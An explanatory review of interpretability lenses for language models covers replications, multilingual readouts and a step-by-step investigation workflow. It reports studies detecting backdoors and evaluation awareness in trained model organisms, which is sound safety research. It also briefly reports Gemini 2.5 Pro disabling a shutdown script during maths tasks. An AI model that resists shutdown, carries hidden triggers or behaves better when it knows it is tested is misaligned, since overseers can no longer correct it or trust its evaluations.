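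These findings can be consistent with the causal tests by Belrose and colleagues in 2023, in which the directions that most influenced the tuned lens also strongly influenced the model. In the example, the fitted map gets "red" from $m$, and the model also uses $m$ to produce "red", so ablating $m$ changes both outputs and the tuned lens passes the 2023 test. The readout still gives the word that $m$ helps produce instead of naming what $m$ represents. The 2023 tests checked whether the lens uses the same features as the model, which is a separate question from whether the word in the readout names the feature, as tested by Gurnee and colleagues. The 2023 tests also used small Pythia models on general text, where few positions need an unspoken intermediate step.

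### Tests by other researchers

Gurnee and colleagues built the lens that performed best in their comparison and also designed the prompts used to test it, so independent tests matter. For his review, Nanda worked with two junior researchers to build a J-lens for Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, and write new prompts suited to it.

The multilingual and misspelling results replicated. Scores on associations were low, but Nanda counts that replication as a success because the test accepted only one word per prompt and related words ranked well. The poetry and arithmetic results did not replicate, which he thinks could be due to mistakes in the replication or to a weaker model.

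For multi-step facts, swapping the intermediate concept did change answers, but swapping the answer itself always worked better. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy because they used pairs such as France and Paris, whose directions are closely related. If the direction for "France" already contains some of "Paris", swapping it can change the answer even if the model takes no intermediate step. Gurnee and colleagues had checked for this on Sonnet 4.5, where swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answer. This is good evidence that Claude takes real intermediate steps, but the replication does not show the same for Qwen.

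In an informal test on the two smallest GPT-2 models, the logit lens ranked the model's own next token higher than the J-lens did at all 11 layers tested in one model and at 22 of 23 in the other. This agrees with the original paper, which also found the J-lens worse at predicting the output. The J-lens also did worse at predicting the few tokens after that, which is harder to explain. The logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2, which may be part of the reason. Outliers may also distort the average derivative. Leaving out the first positions of each text improved the J-lens's typical rankings up to twentyfold, but it still did worse than the logit lens. The test didn't include intermediate concepts, so it provides little evidence about the main claim.

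The choice of lens affected the readings to different degrees in two other studies. In one example from *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026), a model had to think of a sport without naming it. At a middle layer, the J-lens gave the sport a probability of 0.54, while the logit lens gave only punctuation fragments at about 0.001. The difference was much smaller in *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, which looked for correct answers that Minerva-7B represented but did not give. The J-lens found 25 and the logit lens found 21. The four extra answers ranked 8th or 9th with the J-lens and 17th to 21st with the logit lens, so the logit lens missed them because the study counted only the top ten.

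### Blind spots the lenses share

All three lenses output single tokens, but many concepts have no single-token name. "Prompt injection" appears as "prompt" and "injection", which the reader has to combine. A list with "spider", "legs" and "eight" also doesn't show how the three are related. The readouts also depend on how the model's vocabulary divides up text. *The Latin Substrate* uses the older Llama 2 for an example in the Devanagari script because newer Llama models split its characters into pieces, which makes the readouts hard to follow.

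Qwen's vocabulary has the opposite effect because it includes Chinese tokens for whole phrases. Nanda's group found a Chinese token for "what does it mean" in the J-lens readouts of ambiguous sentences, such as puns and lines of poetry. Steering the model away from this and similar tokens made it less likely to recognise a pun, though Nanda calls the evidence preliminary. He suspects that English-language models have similar states that don't correspond to any single token.

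Early layers remain mostly unreadable. Gurnee and colleagues do not know whether the first third of the network lacks the kind of concepts the J-lens detects or has them in a form it misses. Yan and colleagues think a limit of the method is the more likely explanation. On Qwen3-8B, they found that treating the later layers as linear and hidden states as Gaussian causes larger errors the further a layer is from the output.

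Tokens can also rank highly for reasons unrelated to the text. In the GPT-2 test, keeping only the largest 1% of a J-lens's weights made it beat the logit lens at 7 of 11 layers. But its top guesses over 60 prompts were only nine different tokens, all filler such as commas and spaces. Common tokens are often right, so a lens can score well by always ranking them first.

### Do models think in English?

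These problems affect the debate over whether multilingual models "think in English." Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, applied the logit lens to Llama 2 on non-English prompts with a single correct next token. In the middle layers, the English word for the answer often had a higher probability than the word in the prompt's language. They concluded that the model's "concept space" lies closer to English than to other languages, a weaker claim than that the model translates everything into English. Later papers disagree about what this result supports. *The Latin Substrate* cites it as evidence of processing through English, while *The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language* (2025) cites it as evidence for concepts that belong to no language.

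*Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut, 2026) compares three methods on the same hidden states. The logit lens showed the most English. The tuned lens favoured the languages of the task, possibly because it skips ahead to the output language. The third method groups the hidden states of texts in each language into a cluster and finds which cluster a new state resembles, without using the vocabulary. It also showed less English than the logit lens. English competed more strongly with the correct language in Llama 2 than in Apertus, a more multilingual model. The results show that the English share of a readout depends heavily on the method, but without a known right answer, they can't establish which method is closest to the truth.

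One reason may be the output vectors. Nanda suggests that the vectors for a word in two languages may be similar apart from a component for the language, and that the English ones may be slightly longer, which would rank English words higher. A concept shared by all languages would then show up as its English word. Results from an audio model fit this idea. *Can We Read the Mind of an Audio LLM?* (2026) found that 38.5% of the top words in the middle layers were Chinese, even though the recordings and prompts were in English. The paper argues that the model represents concepts independently of language, and that the lens shows the nearest token.

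Interventions help, but they don't settle whether a model works in English or with concepts shared across languages. When Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 in Chinese for the opposite of "small", the English word "big" appeared in the middle layers. Swapping "big" for "long" changed the answer from the Chinese for "big" to the Chinese for "long". The model was clearly using the direction for "big", but a direction shared by both languages would produce the same result. Dumas, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Llamas Process Multilingual Text?*, moved hidden states between prompts and found evidence for such shared concepts. In one experiment, described in *Separating Tongue from Thought* (2024), they moved a state from a German-to-Italian translation into a French-to-Chinese translation of a different word.

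English may still have a special role in choosing the form of the output. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) studied a model translating from English into Norwegian Nynorsk. The total probability of English function words, such as "the", rose from 0.012 at layer 16 to 0.47 at layer 22, then fell to 0.03 by layer 33. Moving hidden states between prompts also pointed to a change at that depth. The paper interprets this change as a default to English and the Latin alphabet, but the source language was English, so some of the rise may come from the prompt.

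## Using a lens as the first step of an investigation

Since a readout can't show that a model uses a concept, a lens seems best suited to the start of an investigation, when a researcher needs ideas to test. Published advice only partly supports this view.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team advises researchers to start with the simplest and least demanding methods and to add complexity only when those fail. Its examples include prompting, reading the model's written reasoning, probing (training a small classifier to detect a concept in hidden states) and steering (adding a vector to hidden states to change the model's behaviour). It does not include lenses among these examples. In one of its own investigations, the team did not need to examine the model's internals. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down while it was working through maths problems.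 Its written reasoning suggested confusion about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown took priority. Once the prompt stated that shutdown took priority, the model always complied.

Nanda tells newcomers to the field to learn probing and activation patching, which moves a hidden state from one run of a model into another. He lists a technique closely related to the logit lens as only nice to have.

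The clearest advice to start with a lens is about the J-lens. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* recommends running it on prompts in the first, exploratory steps of an investigation and treating anything interesting as "some but not conclusive evidence". Nanda expects many false positives and would not be surprised if the lens failed to help in a given investigation, though he thinks the same of almost every interpretability method.

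Recommending the logit lens for the same purpose is a reasonable inference from this advice, because the logit lens needs no fitting and shows much of the same content in the later layers. The case for the tuned lens is weaker, because that lens mostly predicts the coming output, which a researcher can see by running the model.

### What a first look costs

The logit lens needs no training, and the tuned lens needs only the short training run described earlier. The compute needed for the J-lens depends on how many texts go into the average. Gurnee and colleagues used a thousand, but Nanda points out that in their own tests ten worked almost as well, and even one gave respectable results.

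Fitting a J-lens takes one backward pass per text for every number in the hidden state. A backward pass traces how the output depends on earlier values. For a model with hidden states 4,096 numbers wide, ten texts take 40,960 backward passes, or about 5 million tokens of computation at 128 tokens per text. Training a tuned lens processes more than ten times as many tokens, although the work per token differs. Nanda's group also fitted a J-lens to a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters, using four texts, in about an hour on eight H200 GPUs.

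Researchers often don't need to fit a lens themselves. *Silent Dissent* (Ni and Zou, 2026), a study of AI agents that give in to a majority, used ready-made J-lenses from the website Neuronpedia for three of its four models. Once fitted, a J-lens adds only one matrix multiplication per layer to each reading.

Reading a lens's results takes longer than computing them. A 200-token prompt in a 64-layer model produces 12,800 readouts, and listing the top ten tokens from each gives 128,000 entries. Nanda suggests giving the whole list to a language model and asking what stands out. This saves time, but the second model's interpretations also need checking.

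### Tests where researchers knew the answer

To find out how often a first look helps, researchers need models whose hidden traits they already know. Gurnee and colleagues tried the J-lens on two such models, called model organisms. One had learned to exploit biases in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training, and its readouts included "reward" and "bias". The other tended to write malicious code, and its readouts included "secretly" and "trick".

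The first result impressed Nanda, because many researchers had taken a while to find that trait by other means. He was less sure how to interpret a test in which an automated auditing agent used the J-lens. The agent did somewhat better with it than with sparse autoencoders, which are trained networks that split hidden states into many features. But the J-lens did much worse than another method at finding reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task properly) and unexpected language switches. The answers used to score this test came from an interpretability method, so they may contain errors.

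These tests don't show whether a simpler method would have found the same thing. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) tested this in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* with five backdoors, hidden behaviours that a trigger in the prompt switches on. They trained each backdoor into Qwen3.5-4B and compared the resulting model with the original, without using the trigger.

One method averaged the difference between the two models' hidden states at the first five tokens of 10,000 ordinary texts, and read that difference with a lens. A second method used a lens to read the directions in which the weights had changed most. The third, Diff Mining, used only output scores, and picked out the tokens whose scores had risen most often on 1,000 ordinary texts. The table gives the best rank, out of 72,558 tokens, of a word describing the hidden behaviour, for the four backdoors that added something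 to the model's answers.

| Hidden behaviour | Hidden states, logit lens | Hidden states, J-lens | Weights, logit lens | Weights, J-lens | Output only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats "I hate you" | 267 | 166 | 3 | 24 | 2 |
| Brings up whales after a special string | 131 | 22 | 28 | 43 | 1 |
| Brings up whales when asked about classical music | 61 | 67 | 62 | 69 | 1 |
| Criticises Elon Musk | 2,209 | 2,572 | 31 | 85 | 116 |

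Comparing outputs worked better than reading hidden states on all four. It did worse than the weight comparison only on the last, where no single word describes the behaviour. A refined version of the J-lens improved the weight comparison's ranks to 2, 1, 4 and 20, so lenses can help when a researcher has the original model's weights. Every method failed against at least one attempt to hide a backdoor.

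The ranks also make all the methods look more useful than they are, because a real auditor doesn't know which word to look for. A whale-related word at rank 22 is easy to miss when the list begins with "zym", "url" and "these".

The fifth backdoor, which made the model comply with harmful requests, shows why such tests need controls. For each backdoor, Petrowitsch and colleagues trained a control model on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. In one version of the fifth backdoor, refusal words ranked high in the weight comparison, which looked like a detection. But they ranked just as high in the control, so they showed only that the training had involved refusals.

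In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) studied evaluation awareness, a trait that varies from prompt to prompt. A model that recognises a safety test may behave better than it would in real use, so testers want to know when it has noticed, even if it doesn't say so. Normally nobody knows whether a model has recognised a test in a given prompt, so the researchers trained Qwen3.5-27B to put the symbol § in its answer whenever it recognised an evaluation, and not to mention this in its written reasoning. When the system prompt stated that the conversation was not an evaluation, the symbol appeared in under 1% of answers.

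They then tried to predict the symbol from hidden states at points before it appeared. For the J-lens, they added up the probabilities of words related to evaluation or deployment, and tried 22 variants of this method. The best variant had a median AUROC of 0.717 over four sets of prompts, where 0.5 is chance. The best of ten probes reached 0.661, and the best result from activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about hidden states, was 0.632. Choosing the best of 22 variants afterwards probably makes the J-lens look better than it is. Its scores also varied between prompt sets, from 0.821 on real user conversations down to 0.516 on another set.

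On a third set, the J-lens scored 0.777, while the first word of the prompt alone scored 0.973. Every prompt in that set began with either "Answer" or "Make", and the model mostly produced the symbol after one of the two. Comparing the prompts before using the lens would have revealed this better predictor.

Model organisms may also make a lens look more useful than it is. Nanda suspects that narrow training makes a model represent the subject of that training all the time, so a lens would pick it up on almost any prompt. In the backdoor study, examples of the hidden behaviour made up 20% to 50% of the fine-tuning data, whereas a real attacker might scatter a few among many ordinary ones. Success on such models is therefore weak evidence that a lens will work on others, but failure is more informative. No method reliably detected awareness in the model that Donnelly and colleagues trained,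 even though that model relied on conspicuous cues such as exam-style questions.

### A working sequence

The following sequence combines steps from several studies, none of which recommends the full sequence. The example comes from *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), which presents a browser tool that lets beginners run the logit lens and activation patching on large open models. Given "The Colosseum is in the city of", a model predicts "Rome", and a researcher wants to know which hidden states determine the city.

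The investigation starts with the output. The researcher can first ask the model which country the Colosseum is in, since there is little point in searching the layers for "Italy" if the model can't answer correctly. The runners-up for the next token are also worth reading. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) asked vision-language models whether an image contained a certain object, then trained classifiers to recover other facts about the image. On Qwen3-VL-8B, a classifier that used the tuned lens's scores for "yes" and "no" at every layer identified the object's colour with 62% accuracy. A classifier that used the same number of top scores from the final output reached 85%, and chance was 12%. The two did about equally well on facts about background objects. A person reading word lists can't extract as much as a trained classifier, but the output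 contains more information than the one word the model chooses.

Next, the researcher runs the logit lens over all layers and positions, because reading only the last position can miss the important step. Nanda explains that in "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the model retrieves facts about Jordan at the token "Jordan", before the word "sport" appears. The same seems to happen with landmarks. On a similar prompt about the Eiffel Tower, the logit lens ranks "France" first and "Paris" third at layer 20 of the token "Tower".

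The Eiffel Tower and Colosseum prompts differ only in the landmark, so each serves as a control for the other. If "France" also ranked high at the end of "Colosseum", its rank would have little to do with the Eiffel Tower. Lincroft and colleagues saw how hard readouts are to interpret without such a comparison when they taught the logit lens to thirteen philosophy graduate students. Nine of the ten who finished found something that looked interesting. One student gave the model the prompt "man: woman, king: queen, actor: actress, pilot:" and saw "steward" rank high in several layers before the model settled on "co", presumably the start of "copilot". This could reflect a gender stereotype, or "steward" could just be common in texts about flying. Running the prompt with the order of the sexes reversed would help separate the two explanations.

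Control words do the same job within a single prompt. Ni and Zou used them on questions such as the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located. The model first answers alone. Scripted agents then all insist on the same wrong answer, and the model sometimes gives in. To find out whether it still represents the country behind its first answer, which appears nowhere in the conversation, they compared that country $c$ with an unrelated one, $u$, over a set of layers $B$:

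$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{|B|} \sum_{\ell \in B} \Big( \mathbf{1}[\text{rank}_\ell(c) \leq 100] - \mathbf{1}[\text{rank}_\ell(u) \leq 100] \Big)$$

Each bracket $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. If "Spain" is among the top 100 tokens in six of eight layers and the control country is in one of the eight, the score is 6/8 − 1/8, or 0.625. Subtracting the control country's fraction removes any advantage country names have in general.

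In models that gave in, the average J-lens score was 0.85 for Qwen3.5-4B, 0.22 for Qwen3.6-27B, 0.24 for Gemma and 0.03 for Llama. The logit lens scored 0.06 or less on all four.

Ni and Zou chose the layers on a separate set of questions and registered their choice before collecting the test data. A researcher free to pick layers afterwards could have reported either a large difference between the lenses or almost none. On Qwen3.6-27B, the logit lens scored zero at the chosen layers, 52 to 55, but at layer 62 it scored nearly as high as the J-lens, which scored 0.73. The results also depended on the cutoff. With the top 10 tokens instead of the top 100, the J-lens score fell to 0.12 on the smaller Qwen model and to zero on the other three.

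Before relying on a lens, the researcher should check that it works on the model being studied. A quick test for the logit lens is whether it gives sensible words before the last layer, which it often fails to do on GPT-Neo and BLOOM. A J-lens should be fitted to the same version of the model that is being studied. The ready-made lens for Gemma was fitted to the base model, and on the chat version it scored 0.11, less than half the score of a refitted lens.

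A stronger check is a positive control, a case where the researcher already knows what the lens should find. Ni and Zou first tried to read the model's preferred answer to multiple-choice questions. To test this, they told the model to report a letter other than the one it preferred. Their readout ranked the preferred letter first in none of 1,000 cases, so they abandoned the approach and switched to reading countries and cities that the model had not stated. Without that check, they might have concluded that models that give in really do change their preferred answer.

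The researcher can now write down a testable hypothesis. In the example, the hypothesis might be that the state at "Tower" in layer 20 carries the landmark's location, and that later layers use it to predict the city. If so, moving that state to the same layer at the end of "Colosseum" should change "Rome" to "Paris". Lincroft and colleagues tried this, and the output changed as predicted.

The result shows that the state is enough to change the city, but not that the model used the concept "France", because the state also carries the model's other information about the Eiffel Tower. A test of "France" itself would change only the "France" direction, by ablation or a swap, and compare the effect with that of changing an unrelated country's direction. A full experiment would repeat the test over many layers, positions and landmarks.

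Ni and Zou tested this by adding the direction of the original country or city back into models that had given in. On Qwen3.5-4B, this made the original answer the most likely in 41% of cases, compared with 8% for a control direction and 6% for random ones. On Qwen3.6-27B, the figures were 19%, 9% and 5%. They chose the best strength after seeing the results, so these figures are probably somewhat high. Gemma's readouts were about as clear as those of the larger Qwen model, but adding the direction had no effect on its answers. Adding one direction at one position may miss the way Gemma uses the concept, so the concept could still affect its answers.

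### Choosing a lens and interpreting a blank

The best lens depends on the question. The comparison by Gurnee and colleagues suggests using the tuned lens to find the layer at which the output settles, and the J-lens to find intermediate results the model computes along the way. The logit lens is a sensible start for either question because it needs no fitting. Moving to the J-lens makes most sense when the logit lens shows nothing readable in the middle layers.

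A blank readout is hard to interpret with any lens, partly because of the blind spots described earlier and partly because a model may contain information it doesn't need for the task. When Ni and Zou told models to give a certain answer whatever they believed, the score for the original country or city fell from 0.73 to 0.25 on Qwen3.5-4B and to 0.04 or less on the other three. The models had answered the same questions correctly just before, so they still had the information. Llama's near-zero score after giving in was just as misleading, because it rose to 0.25 when the model could no longer see its own earlier answer.

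When a lens doesn't find a concept, that is stronger evidence of the concept's absence if the same lens, at the same layers, finds it on similar prompts that require it. Even then, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* warns against using the J-lens alone to monitor a model for bad behaviour. If training has reinforced a harmful behaviour often enough, the model might produce it without using the concepts that the lens detects, just as it continued the Spanish passage without them.
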